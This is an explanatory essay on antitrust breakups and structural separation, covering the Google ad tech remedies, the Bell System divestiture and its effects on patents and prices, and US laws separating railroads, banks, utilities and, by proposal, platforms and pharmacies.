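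Critics also think Brinkema put the tests in the wrong order. Vaheesan cites *du Pont*, a 1961 case in which the Supreme Court called divestiture the "most effective" of antitrust remedies. A lower court had let the chemical company du Pont keep its shares in General Motors because a sale would hurt innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a judge must first find a remedy that restores competition and may consider private hardship only when choosing between remedies that would work. The Justice Department relies on the same passage in its search appeal. Brinkema could reply that she found her conduct rules sufficient. Du Pont also only had to sell shares, which is much easier than dividing a working auction.

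| Test | What the judge asks | A case that favours a breakup | A case against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | Did the illegal conduct create or preserve the monopoly? | Standard Oil, which bought the rivals it had squeezed | Chrome, which Google did not use to impose its illegal restraints |
| Separability | Could the parts run as separate businesses? | Standard Oil's subsidiaries, which were already companies | United Shoe's single factory |
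| Cost | Who else would lose, and would a milder remedy work? | du Pont's stake in General Motors | The small websites that use DFP without charge |
| Supervision | Can anyone check that the firm obeys conduct rules? | An auction that its owner can alter in secret | Contract terms that a rival can read |

### Rewriting the auction

The order in the advertising case shows how detailed a conduct remedy has to be. Google's exchange, AdX, used to have a "last look", which let it see the best bid from other exchanges before making its own. Suppose a rival exchange bids $2.00 for a thousand views of an advertisement, and an advertiser on AdX would pay up to $3.00. With a last look, AdX can win at $2.01. Without one, it has to bid without knowing the rival's price and might offer $2.60 to be safe, so the website earns 59 cents more. The order forbids the last look, along with the "first look" that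 let AdX buy space before others could bid. It also ends Google's "unified pricing rules", which had stopped websites from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for its rivals.

Other parts of the order open Google's systems to outsiders. Megan Kirkwood's *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (2026) explains that Google must connect both AdX and DFP to Prebid, free software that lets a website offer its space to many exchanges at once. Google must also let websites take their data to a rival ad server, and its main buying tool for advertisers can no longer favour its own exchange. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) presents all this as a victory and says that Google offered several concessions only under pressure from the trial. The chief executive of PubMatic, a rival exchange, expects the order to open the market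 for the first time in about 15 years.

Such rules leave Google with a financial incentive to get round them. Suppose websites sell $10 billion of advertising a year through all exchanges, and AdX keeps a fifth of the sales made through it. A small change in the bidding software that moved 1% of all sales to AdX would earn Google another $20 million a year. An independent owner of the ad server would gain nothing from the same change. The government warned Brinkema that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect".

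The government showed that Google had repeatedly replaced old ways of favouring itself with new ones. In its own lawsuit, the rival exchange Index Exchange describes Project Poirot, a 2017 programme that cut bids on competing exchanges by as much as 90%. Google ran it through DV360, its buying tool for large advertisers, which Judge Brinkema exempted from the duties to share data and connect with rivals. She also rejected almost all the proposed rules against retaliation. The order lasts six years, and Google will appoint an internal monitor to track its compliance. Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, expects Google's control of the market to continue.

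Brinkema answered that courts do not order breakups to remove every incentive for a firm to break the law again. This fairly describes American practice since the Microsoft ruling. Her approach means that someone has to monitor the auction closely for six years, and the rules will accomplish little if nobody can tell why AdX won.

### Europe and the appeals

The European Union could still order a sale. In September 2025, the European Commission found in *Case AT.40670* (2025) that Google had abused its dominance in much the same way, and fined it €2.95 billion. The Commission said that only the sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem, according to Constantin's *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (2026). But Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026) recounts that the Commission put off the decision and asked Google to propose a solution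 first. In November 2025 Google offered commitments much like the rules that Brinkema later adopted. The competition lawyer Damien Geradin called them "entirely useless".

The Commission can accept those commitments, demand stricter ones or order the sale. The EU regulation behind the decision allows a structural remedy, such as a sale, only if no conduct remedy would be equally effective or if every equally effective one would burden the company more. The Commission will therefore struggle to justify a sale if the American order works, but will have a much stronger case if Google gets round it. Even then, a sale limited to Europe would be awkward because the same exchange serves websites and advertisers elsewhere. Google has asked the EU courts to annul the decision.

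None of the American rulings against Google is final. In the search case, Google has appealed the whole judgment. The government has cross-appealed only over the payments, so it is no longer seeking the sale of Chrome. Both sides asked the court to hear arguments as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google has also appealed in the advertising case, and in September the government left open the possibility of appealing the refusal to order a breakup. Publishers including Gannett and the Daily Mail have their own suit against Google and have opposed its request to pause it.

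Federal agencies have lost all three of their attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The FTC's case against Amazon and the Justice Department's case against Apple have not gone to trial yet. Apple built the iPhone and its App Store itself, so if the government won and asked for a breakup, it would have to overcome the appeals court's doubts in the Microsoft case about dividing a company that grew from within.

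## What did the breakup of the Bell System achieve, and did it last?

The Bell System was much easier to divide than Apple would be, because it was a group of companies under one parent, AT&T. Local operating companies ran the lines into homes and offices, Long Lines carried calls between cities, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. In 1974 the group had a million employees, or about 1.1% of the workforce, and revenue equal to 1.7% of GDP, according to Watzinger and Schnitzer. Apple's revenue in 2020 was equal to 1.3% of GDP. Bell had about 85% of both local and long-distance service and 82% of the market for telephone equipment.

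### How local lines kept rivals out

If a company built its own radio link between Chicago and St. Louis to sell cheap calls, each call still had to start and end on local lines that Bell owned. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1983), filed in a related case, calls these lines a "bottleneck". A firm that owns them and also sells long-distance calls is able to hold back its long-distance rivals and has a reason to do so.

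Bell did so in fairly petty ways. Weiser (2005), in *The Behemoth Is Dead. Long Live the Behemoth*, recalls that it made rivals' customers dial extra digits and gave them worse connections. Until 1968 it also barred customers from attaching telephones it had not supplied. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) struck down that rule, Bell required outside telephones to have a protective device that only Bell provided. The local companies bought nearly all their own equipment from Western Electric.

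The government also accused Bell of using profits from its monopoly services to undercut competitors elsewhere. AT&T's managers said the opposite, that long-distance profits kept local service cheap. Local rates did rise after the breakup, which supports AT&T's claim but does little to justify making customers of rival long-distance companies dial extra digits.

### The 1956 decree and its free patents

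The government first tried to break up Bell in 1949, when it sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the breakup. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides agree on. AT&T had suggested much of the decree, which left the company whole but required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and kept it out of every business except telecommunications.

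Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, tested whether the free licences helped other inventors. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so they counted citations. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technology class that had as many citations up to 1949. The two groups were then cited at the same rate until 1954. Over the first five years of free licensing, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than the matched ones. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but about 6% among large, old companies.

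None of this increase came from the telecommunications industry, although 42% of the patents had their main use there. An inventor could now use Bell's patents to design a better telephone, but Bell's local companies would still refuse to connect it. In other industries, Bell didn't control the customers. Bell had invented the transistor, and Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the suit with helping to start the commercial semiconductor industry. This conduct remedy therefore did a lot of good in other industries, but not in telecommunications, the market the government had sued over.

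### The suit and the 1982 decree

The Justice Department sued again in November 1974, this time seeking to separate AT&T from its local companies as well as from Western Electric. The trial began in January 1981 before Judge Harold Greene. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* recounts that much of the new Reagan administration wanted to drop the case, and that the Defense Department again warned of harm to national security. William Baxter, the law professor who ran the Antitrust Division, refused to drop it. In September, Greene declined to dismiss the case and wrote that the government's evidence showed Bell had "violated the antitrust laws in a number of ways".

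AT&T's managers now expected to lose, and settled in January 1982. They gave up the local companies, which they considered the least profitable part of the business, and kept Long Lines, Western Electric and Bell Labs. In return, the government lifted the 1956 ban that had kept AT&T from selling computers. Most newspapers called the settlement a victory for AT&T.

The new decree combined a breakup with rules of conduct. Gilroy (1984), in *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture*, sets out the main terms:

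- **Separation.** AT&T had to spin off the local business of its 22 wholly owned operating companies. They took about 77% of Bell's assets and became part of seven regional holding companies, which people nicknamed the Baby Bells.
- **Equal access.** The local companies had to give every long-distance carrier connections of the same type, quality and price as AT&T's. The deadline was September 1985 for a third of their lines and September 1986 for the rest, with exceptions for some old or small exchanges.
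- **Business restrictions.** The regional companies could not sell long-distance or information services, or make equipment. Judge Greene softened this by letting them sell telephones made by others and publish the Yellow Pages. They could also ask him to lift a restriction if they showed there was "no substantial possibility" of using their local monopoly to impede competition in the new market.

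The separation took effect on January 1, 1984. As with Standard Oil, the old shareholders received stock in every successor, with one share in each regional company for every ten AT&T shares. This shared ownership mattered less than it had in 1911, because AT&T had about three million shareholders and none had a stake like Rockefeller's. The regional companies also had little reason to favour AT&T, which was now one supplier among several. They and AT&T bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

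### More patents, mostly from other companies

Watzinger and Schnitzer asked whether these newcomers invented anything Bell would not have. The Patent Office sorts inventions into thousands of narrow technology groups, and they called a group a Bell field if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They compared the 232 Bell fields with 6,144 other groups from the same 75 branches of technology, counting only patents by inventors living in the United States.

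The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the growth that would probably have happened anyway:

Effect = (change in Bell fields since 1981) − (change in similar fields since 1981)

Suppose patents in one branch's Bell fields rise from 75 to 100 a year, while patents in the similar fields rise from 60 to 71. The estimated effect of the breakup is 25 − 11 = 14 patents a year, about 19% of the original 75. This estimate is valid only if the two sets of fields would have grown by the same amount without the breakup. Nobody can check that directly, but the two sets grew in parallel from 1974 to 1980, while the suit was pending.

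The actual estimate was 14.2 extra patents a year per branch from 1982 to 1990, an increase of 19.0% (95% confidence interval 7.0% to 31.1%). Across the 75 branches, this comes to about 1,065 patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents by American inventors. Companies other than Bell produced the whole increase. Firms that already held patents accounted for 63% of it and newcomers for the rest, so many of Bell's potential competitors already existed.

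Bell itself patented less. Its successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the study estimates Bell would have filed if it had stayed whole, a drop equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. The estimate is a weighted average of patent counts from IBM (49%), Kodak (40%) and General Electric (11%), with the weights chosen to match Bell's record up to 1981 as closely as possible. But the number of the successors' patents that ranked in the most-cited tenth of their field rose.

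The estimates for Bell are less certain than the one for the whole industry because they are based on only a few companies. The government also dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement, which may have changed how much IBM invented. Still, the results do not support the fear that a breakup would end important work at Bell Labs, at least in the 1980s.

Because Bell had no competitors, it could keep inventions from the public, and it sometimes did. Schnitzer and Watzinger give the example of the answering machine, which Bell Labs developed in 1934. Managers withheld it because they thought people would make fewer calls if a machine might record them.

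### What the patent counts leave out

A patent shows that somebody had a new idea, but not that the idea sold or made calls cheaper. Companies may also have patented a larger share of their inventions after the breakup, because they had more competitors to guard against and because Congress set up a specialised court for patent appeals in 1982, which may have made patents more attractive. The study's best evidence against this is that telecommunications companies outside Bell also spent more on research. Their research budgets rose from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983. Leaving out software and data patents, which were growing for other reasons, lowers the main estimate only to 16.1%.

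A harder problem is that the 19% is the effect of the whole decree, which separated the companies, required equal access and freed AT&T to enter the computer business. For long-distance service, at least, Robert Crandall could therefore still be right that equal access alone would have been enough. His argument is less convincing for equipment, because equal access for long-distance carriers would not have stopped a local company from buying its switches from a sister company. Separation removed the motive for doing so. The decree also banned such favouritism outright, but judging from Bell's earlier behaviour, a ban alone might not have achieved much.

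The data also stop in 1990, so they don't cover the later cuts at Bell Labs. The lab went to AT&T's equipment business, which became a separate company, Lucent, in the 1990s, and after several rounds of cuts little of the lab remained. The breakup may have contributed by removing the monopoly that had paid for long-term research. But Nortel, the main Canadian equipment maker, also cut its research heavily, even though Canada had not broken up its telephone company.

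### Phone bills and the comparison with Canada

The economist Eli Noam has reached opposite verdicts on the breakup. In *10 Years After Bell's Breakup*, Noam (1994) called it "the correct move". Average telephone rates had risen half as fast as inflation, and the share of households with a telephone had grown from 91.4% to 94.2%, and from 80.1% to 83.7% among the poorest fifth. Productivity had also risen, he wrote, though some jobs were lost as a result. He acknowledged that new technology explained part of these gains, but he could not tell how much.

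Noam (2008), in *Did AT&T Die in Vain?*, compared the United States with Canada, which had a similar telephone industry and similar regulators but left its dominant company, Bell Canada, intact.

| Measure | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in telecommunications prices, 1984–2004 | 20% | 18% |
| Growth in revenue after inflation, 1983 to 2007 or 2008 | 31% (AT&T's successors) | 64% (Bell Canada) |
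| Investment per person, 2006 | $195 | $145 |
| HHI of telecommunications services, 1984 | 2,145 (after the breakup) | about 2,220 |
| HHI of telecommunications services, 2007 | 2,986 | 2,463 |

Noam concluded that the breakup brought few of the promised benefits. Mobile calls were much cheaper in the United States, but he did not credit the breakup with that. He would have preferred to split AT&T into perhaps four regional companies, each free to sell local service, long distance and equipment.

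The price comparison is the best evidence against the claim that the breakup made telephone service cheaper. If it had, American prices should have risen by clearly less than Canadian ones. But Canada is an imperfect control group, because it could benefit from changes in the United States. Its carriers could buy equipment that American competition had improved. Nortel, then called Northern Telecom, grew quickly after 1984, when the regional companies were looking for suppliers other than AT&T. Canada also opened its long-distance market to competition in 1992. Without the American breakup, Canadian prices might have risen more.

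Separation may even have kept some prices up. Suppose it costs a local company 1 cent to connect a minute of a long-distance call, and it charges the carrier 5 cents. The carrier has no other costs and sells a customer 100 minutes at 10 cents each, for a profit of $5.00. At 8 cents the customer would talk for 150 minutes, but the carrier would earn only $4.50, so it keeps the price at 10 cents. If one company owned both the line and the carrier, each minute would cost it only 1 cent. It would earn $9.00 at 10 cents and $10.50 at 8 cents, so it would cut the price.

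Economists call this problem double marginalization, because two companies each add a markup. *Does Bell Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Benefit Consumers?* (2002) found that long-distance bills fell in New York and Texas after regulators let the local Bell company sell long-distance service there, and suggested that ending the double markup was the reason. The arrival of another strong competitor could also explain part of the fall.

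### How the pieces came back together

Congress replaced the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act let a regional company sell long-distance service to its own local customers once it had opened its network to local rivals and regulators had approved its entry, state by state. Congress expected AT&T and the regional companies to enter each other's markets.

The Act worked badly, disappointing even people who had wanted it to succeed. Crandall (2005), in *The End of the Road for Long-Distance Companies…and Most Telecom Regulation*, complains that the last approvals did not come until 2003. Meanwhile, regulators let new local companies lease the regional companies' entire networks at low rates. Courts overturned those rules, and most of the new companies failed.

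The regional companies had more success buying one another.

| Regional company in 1984 | What happened to it | Now part of |
|---|---|---|
| Southwestern Bell | Became SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name | AT&T |
| Pacific Telesis | SBC bought it in 1997 | AT&T |
| Ameritech | SBC bought it in 1999 | AT&T |
| BellSouth | The renamed AT&T bought it in 2006 | AT&T |
| Bell Atlantic | Merged with NYNEX in 1997 and GTE in 2000, and became Verizon | Verizon |
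| NYNEX | Merged with Bell Atlantic | Verizon |
| U.S. West | Qwest bought it in 2000 | Lumen |

In 1984 the old AT&T kept long distance, which looked like the better half of the business. But long distance stopped being a separate product as mobile companies began to sell bundles of minutes that customers could use for any call in the country. AT&T paid $110 billion for two cable companies to reach homes without using the local companies' lines, then sold the cable companies at a large loss. By 2005 the revenues of the big long-distance carriers were falling by 10 to 15% a year. The decree had forbidden AT&T to buy back its local companies, but one of them now bought AT&T for $16 billion, and Verizon bought MCI, AT&T's oldest long-distance rival.

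The government objected to only a small part of the AT&T deal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2005) identified, in 11 metropolitan areas, hundreds of commercial buildings to which SBC and AT&T owned the only two direct lines. The companies had to give a competitor rights to some of the fibre into those buildings for at least ten years. In March 2006 the new AT&T agreed to buy BellSouth for $67 billion.

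### Undone, or out of date?

These mergers can be read as undoing the breakup, but the market was still much less concentrated in 2007 than before the breakup. Bell alone had about 91% of the old market, which puts its HHI above 8,200. By Noam's figures, AT&T had 42% of the national market in 2007 and Verizon 28%. That market was still highly concentrated, and Economics and Technology, Inc., a consulting firm, wrote that the American industry had become more concentrated than before the 1996 Act. A competitor of Bell Canada filed the firm's report with the Canadian regulator.

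On the other reading, the mergers did little harm because new rivals had arrived. In *The AT&T/BellSouth Merger*, Winston and Crandall (2006) argued that the deal posed "no threat whatsoever" to competition. The two companies sold telephone service in different regions, and both were losing customers to mobile phones and to internet calling, often sold by cable companies.

That was a good argument about household telephone calls, but it was too broad. The merger ended the possibility that AT&T and BellSouth might one day enter each other's regions. The bottleneck also remained in some places. Months earlier, the U.S. Department of Justice had reported that SBC owned the only line into the vast majority of commercial buildings in its territory. Adding another line could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per building.

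The breakup probably did not let in most of these rivals, either. The FCC and the courts had opened the markets for telephones and long-distance calls before 1982, although competitors still had only about 8% of long-distance revenue just before the breakup. Cable companies in Canada also started selling telephone service, with more success than those in the United States. The breakup deserves more credit for the equipment market, where Western Electric's share of Bell's purchases fell within two years. Those benefits did not depend on keeping the seven regional companies separate permanently. Newer technology did more than the decree to make the later mergers tolerable.

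The United States now has three national mobile carriers, AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, after T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020. AT&T is still buying fibre networks. Blackman reports in *New fiber buys, AI grid systems, Starlink broadsides* (2026) that AT&T's chief executive does not see Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, as a threat on the ground. In *US telecom retail holds up* (2026), Moore also questions whether Starlink can become a national mobile operator.

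T-Mobile is a bigger threat to AT&T. Steele (2026) writes in *T-Mobile retains 5G crown as AT&T falls massively behind Verizon* that T-Mobile's customers can use a full 5G network 71% of the time, compared with 4.4% for AT&T's. AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile in 2011, but the Justice Department sued to block the deal.

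## Can the law keep certain businesses under separate ownership?

The Bell decree put local telephone lines and long-distance service under different owners, but it applied to one company and came after seven years of litigation. Congress has sometimes imposed the same kind of separation on a whole industry by statute, without proof that any firm had broken the law. It did so for railroads in 1906, for banks in 1933 and 1956, and for gas and electric utilities in 1935. Most of those rules are gone, and campaigners now want new ones for online platforms, pharmacies and AI companies.

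### Removing the motive

Suppose a railroad is the only way to get coal from a valley to New York, where a ton sells for $4. Mining a ton costs $2, hauling it costs the railroad $1, and regulators cap the freight charge at $1.50. The railroad earns 50 cents when it hauls a ton for an independent mine. It earns $1 on a ton from a mine it owns, because it also keeps the profit on the coal. If it has one spare car that holds 40 tons, it makes $20 by sending the car to the independent mine and $40 by sending it to its own.

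A common carriage law can order the railroad to serve its own mine and the independent mine on equal terms. But if the independent mine's cars keep arriving late, officials have to find out why. Under a structural separation, the railroad is not allowed to own mines. It earns 50 cents on every ton, whoever mined it, so it has no reason to favor one mine over another. Khan (2019) points out in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* that this spares officials from constantly monitoring the firm.

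The motive is weaker if nobody caps the freight charge. The railroad could then charge $2 and earn $1 on anyone's coal, and it could earn more from an independent mine that dug coal more cheaply than its own. Separation is therefore most useful where the owner of a bottleneck can't just charge more for access.

### Railroads and coal

Around 1900, six firms owned 90% of America's anthracite, the hard coal that heated many eastern homes, and a handful of railroads controlled the market. Independent mine owners complained that the railroads would not give them enough rail cars. In 1906 Congress added the "commodities clause" to the Hepburn Act, a railroad law. From May 1908, a railroad could not carry across state lines any goods that it had mined or made, or in which it had "any interest direct or indirect", except supplies for its own use. Senators from timber states won an exemption for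 lumber, and oil and gas interests got pipelines excluded, so Standard Oil could keep shipping its own oil through its own pipelines.

The government sued six railroads that had kept their mines. One of them, the Delaware & Hudson, replied that Congress was taking its property. This argument had some merit, because states such as Pennsylvania had encouraged railroads to buy coal land. In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the clause but interpreted it very narrowly. A railroad could carry coal it had mined if it sold the coal before shipping it. It could also carry the coal of a genuinely separate company in which it owned any number of shares, because the Court decided that "any interest direct or indirect" did not cover share ownership.

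The Delaware, Lackawanna & Western Railroad used the first of these loopholes. It set up a coal company with $6.8 million in capital to buy the railroad's coal at the mouth of the mine. The railroad's vice president was the coal company's president, the two companies shared directors and an office building, and their contract effectively stopped the coal company from dealing with anyone else. The U.S. Supreme Court had held in 1911 that a railroad could not use its shares to run a coal company as one of its own departments. In 1915 it ruled that the Lackawanna's arrangement was not a real sale, and in 1920 it ordered the Reading group to separate its railroad and coal businesses completely.

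Under these later rulings, judges had to decide how close two companies were, an inquiry that separation was supposed to avoid. In 1913, in *Delaware, Lackawanna & Western Railroad Company v. United States of America*, the Court had said that the clause covered all shipments within its terms, "however innocent in themselves". A separation rule is meant to work this way, but it is hard to apply once share ownership is allowed. Khan writes that by the 1920s the clause barred any unity of control, including through a holding company. But in 1936 the Court let a railroad owned by U.S. Steel keep carrying its sister companies' steel. Congress dropped the clause in 1995.

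### Banks and securities

The Banking Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which buy new shares and bonds from companies and sell them to the public. A bank that did both could get a struggling borrower to issue bonds, sell the bonds to its own depositors, and have the borrower repay the bank with the proceeds. Four sections of the law, usually called Glass-Steagall after the law's sponsors, were meant to prevent this.

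| Section | Rule | Since 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | A bank may trade most securities only on its customers' orders, and may not underwrite them | In force |
| 20 | A bank may not be affiliated with a firm "engaged principally" in underwriting securities | Repealed |
| 21 | A securities firm may not take deposits | In force |
| 32 | A bank and a securities firm may not share directors or officers | Repealed |

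At first, Glass–Steagall did separate commercial banking from investment banking. J.P. Morgan stayed a commercial bank, and some of its partners left in 1935 to found Morgan Stanley. But the Heritage Foundation's *The Glass–Steagall Act* notes that the law never specified which securities activities a bank's affiliates could carry on. Banks could always deal in government bonds, so an affiliate that dealt mostly in those was arguably not "engaged principally" in anything forbidden.

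In 1987 the Federal Reserve accepted this argument and let affiliates earn up to 5% of their revenue from underwriting other securities. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and to 25% in 1996. An affiliate with $900 million of revenue from government bonds could earn $100 million from otherwise forbidden underwriting under the 10% limit, and $300 million under the 25% limit. The group could also raise this allowance by moving more of its government bond trading into the affiliate.

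Banks wanted this business because their best customers, large companies, were borrowing directly from investors instead. Bank loans fell from about 22% of the liabilities of nonfinancial companies in 1974 to 13.7% in 1994. In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, which owned both insurers and a large securities firm. The law gave a new bank holding company two years to sell businesses it could not own, and Congress repealed sections 20 and 32 before the two years ended.

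The economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan tested the original reason for the separation in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (1994). They compared securities that commercial banks had underwritten before 1933 with those that investment banks had underwritten. If commercial banks had been dumping bad loans on the public, their securities should have done worse, but they did not. Investors seem to have known about the conflict of interest and allowed for it, which pushed commercial banks towards safer issues.

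A second study gives the separation some support. Kroszner and Rajan (1995), in *Organization Structure and Credibility*, found that banks got higher prices for the securities they underwrote when they did this work in a separate affiliate rather than an internal department, apparently because buyers trusted the affiliate more. Kroszner and Rajan infer that regulators may be right to want "firewalls" inside a bank, but that banks might build them anyway to win customers. Both results concern buyers of securities in the 1920s and do not show whether separation protects depositors or limits the power of large banks.

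Firewalls can also fail when they are most needed. *Securities Activities in Banking Conglomerates*, a 1997 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, calls the insulation they give a bank "more apparent than real". A bank has strong reasons to rescue a failing securities affiliate, because the affiliate's failure may cause the bank's own depositors to panic. The paper argues that it is better to fix the government guarantees that encourage banks to take risks.

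### Did the repeal cause the 2008 crisis?

Many politicians have blamed the repeal of Glass-Steagall for the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the 2016 Republican platform called for bringing the law back, and the Democratic platform called for a modernized version.

Most of the firms that failed do not fit this account. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks, which the 1933 act had required to be separate from commercial banks. Washington Mutual lost its money on home loans, which Glass-Steagall had never restricted. Commercial banks could already buy mortgage-backed securities before 1999. The repeal helped a little in the crisis by making it easier for JPMorgan Chase to take over Bear Stearns.

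Citigroup, which Citicorp and Travelers formed, is the best example on the other side. It needed $45 billion of government capital and a guarantee on about $300 billion of its assets. But many of its losses came from mortgage securities, some held in off-balance-sheet funds of a type Citicorp pioneered in 1988, when the act was still in force.

A more general argument is that cheap, insured deposits helped universal banks expand their trading. The Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* notes that commercial and investment banking are both risky, and frames the dispute as whether a firm with insured deposits should combine them. The repeal was probably not a main cause of the crisis, but it let Citigroup become larger and more complicated for the government to rescue. The repeal's promised benefits also proved modest. Five years later, most mergers had been between banks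 rather than across industries, and by 2005 Citigroup had shed most of the Travelers insurance business.

### Electric utilities

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 went much further than Glass-Steagall. Eight groups controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry, often through pyramids of holding companies. A parent company could overcharge its own utilities for engineering services or loans, and the utilities then passed the cost on to customers. State regulators could inspect the local utility's books but had little power over a parent in another state.

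The industry called Section 11 the "death sentence". It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial regulator, to reduce each group to "a single integrated public-utility system", roughly a set of connected power plants and lines in one region. The group could keep related businesses if they served that system. It could keep a second system only if that system was nearby, would lose substantial cost savings if run independently, and did not make the group too large for local management and effective regulation. Section 11 also limited each group to two layers of holding companies above any utility.

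Utility holding companies fought the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 in court for a decade. The SEC ordered the North American Company, which had interests in about 80 companies, to keep only its system around St. Louis, and the Supreme Court upheld that order in 1946. Between 1938 and 1958 the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 to 18, a restructuring on a scale no antitrust court has matched.

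Section 11 had two advantages over the commodities clause. A specialist agency reviewed each group's plan and could reject a sham, and the agency had a fairly concrete test because it could consult a map of power lines. It also mattered less if the same shareholders owned all the pieces, as they had after the breakup of Standard Oil. The pieces sold electricity in different places and would never have competed much. The aim was to make each small and simple enough for a state regulator to control.

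By the early 1980s the SEC thought the act had achieved its purpose and recommended repeal. In 1992 Congress exempted companies that owned only wholesale power plants. Investors also found ways to avoid the act, which defined a holding company by its voting power. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, held less than 10% of the votes in the utility group MidAmerican but most of its economic value, through shares with almost no voting rights. Congress repealed the act in 2005. Early the next year Berkshire converted those shares into voting stock, and MidAmerican bought PacifiCorp, a utility serving six western states.

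Supporters of repeal could cite that purchase as investment the act had discouraged. Its effect on electricity bills is harder to judge because many states had recently changed how they regulated power sales.

### Banks and other businesses

Of the four, only the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 survives. It separates banking from commerce, so a company that controls a bank generally cannot also own a carmaker or a supermarket. A bank that owned a supermarket might refuse loans to rival supermarkets, or keep lending to its own after it could no longer repay. Khan traces the separation to the Bank of England's 1694 charter.

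The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 gave companies with two or more banks two years to sell their other businesses, except those the Federal Reserve considered closely related to banking. By 1970 the six largest American banks had each put themselves under a holding company that owned only one bank, so the act didn't apply and the parent could enter other businesses. Congress then extended the act to these companies.

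Another gap in the law still lets a commercial company own an industrial loan company, a special kind of bank that a few states charter, without becoming a bank holding company. Walmart applied for one in 2005. Critics worried that it would press its bank to ignore credit problems, and that similar banks at Target and Home Depot would lend mainly for purchases from those stores. Walmart withdrew its application in 2007 after business groups, unions and members of Congress objected. But in 2020 federal regulators approved an industrial loan company for the payments company Square.

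The separation has weakened from the banks' side as well. The 1999 law let some groups keep businesses in physical commodities, and Goldman Sachs came to own warehouses full of aluminum. A public outcry in 2013 led several large banks to sell such holdings. Khan's article also cites the law professor Mehrsa Baradaran, who thinks that loosening the rule to let commercial firms own banks could make the financial system more diverse and less fragile. A profitable retailer that owned a bank might well help it survive a bad year for lending, but losses at the retailer could also cause a run on the bank.

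### Platforms and the shops on them

Khan's main proposal is to apply the same rule to dominant online platforms, which would stop Amazon from selling its own goods on its marketplace. Apple runs the App Store and offers a music service that competes with Spotify, which accused Apple in 2016 of blocking an update to its app. A platform can favour its own products, as a railroad could. It can also study its rivals' sales, a danger Khan had raised in 2017. If a merchant discovers that people will pay for a better laptop stand, Amazon can learn this from the merchant's sales and use it to plan its own products. Khan reports that some investors avoid start-ups in the "kill zone", the markets close to the large platforms' businesses.

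Khan thinks antitrust suits are a poor substitute for separation. One survey she cites found that courts threw out 97% of cases under the rule of reason at the first step, because the plaintiff had not proved harm to competition. Conduct rules have often disappointed too. Comcast, for example, broke the conditions regulators set when they let it buy NBC, and had to pay $800,000. Khan also wants separation to stop platforms from using protected profits to enter new markets, and to limit the damage if a platform fails.

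The main objection to separation is that customers can benefit when a platform also sells its own products. Amazon's own batteries, like a supermarket's own-label beans, are often cheaper than famous brands, and separation would remove them even if Amazon had treated no one unfairly. A single owner may also charge less than two firms that each add a markup. Such double markups seem to have kept long-distance calls expensive after the Bell breakup. It is also hard to define where a platform ends. A phone needs an app for making calls, but a strict rule would prevent Apple from supplying one.

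The legal scholar Thomas Lambert prefers case-by-case antitrust for platforms. He argues that rules written in advance require information officials don't have, and that permanent oversight gives firms a reason to capture the regulator. The risk of capture favours separation over conduct rules, since a separated firm needs less oversight. The lack of information counts against both. To require separation, Congress would have to know in advance that the harm from combining two businesses usually exceeds the savings. Congress could judge that more easily for six coal railroads than it can for every product Amazon might sell.

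In October 2020 the Democratic staff of a House subcommittee published a 449-page report on Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple, which recommended structural separations. Picker observed in *Structural Separation and Self-Preferencing* that the report's recommendations for digital markets were separate from those for antitrust law, and that this suggested limits on what antitrust could do. A 2021 bill covered platforms with at least 50 million American users a month and $600 billion in sales or market value. A committee approved it, but the full House never voted on it.

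### Pharmacies

The most active attempts at separation today concern pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs), which run drug coverage for insurers and employers and decide how much to pay pharmacies for each prescription. Three PBMs have almost 80% of the market, according to figures from the research organization KFF reported by the Manchester Times, and their owners (CVS, Cigna and UnitedHealth) also sell health insurance. CVS also has thousands of drugstores, so its PBM, Caremark, sets the payments to CVS's competitors.

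The Tennessee Pharmacists Association, which represents many of those competitors, cites a state audit that found Caremark paid its affiliated pharmacies up to 16,000% more than others for the same drug. That is the most extreme case, but better service can't easily explain it. The association also says that PBM abuses have contributed to the loss of 620 Tennessee pharmacies since 2017.

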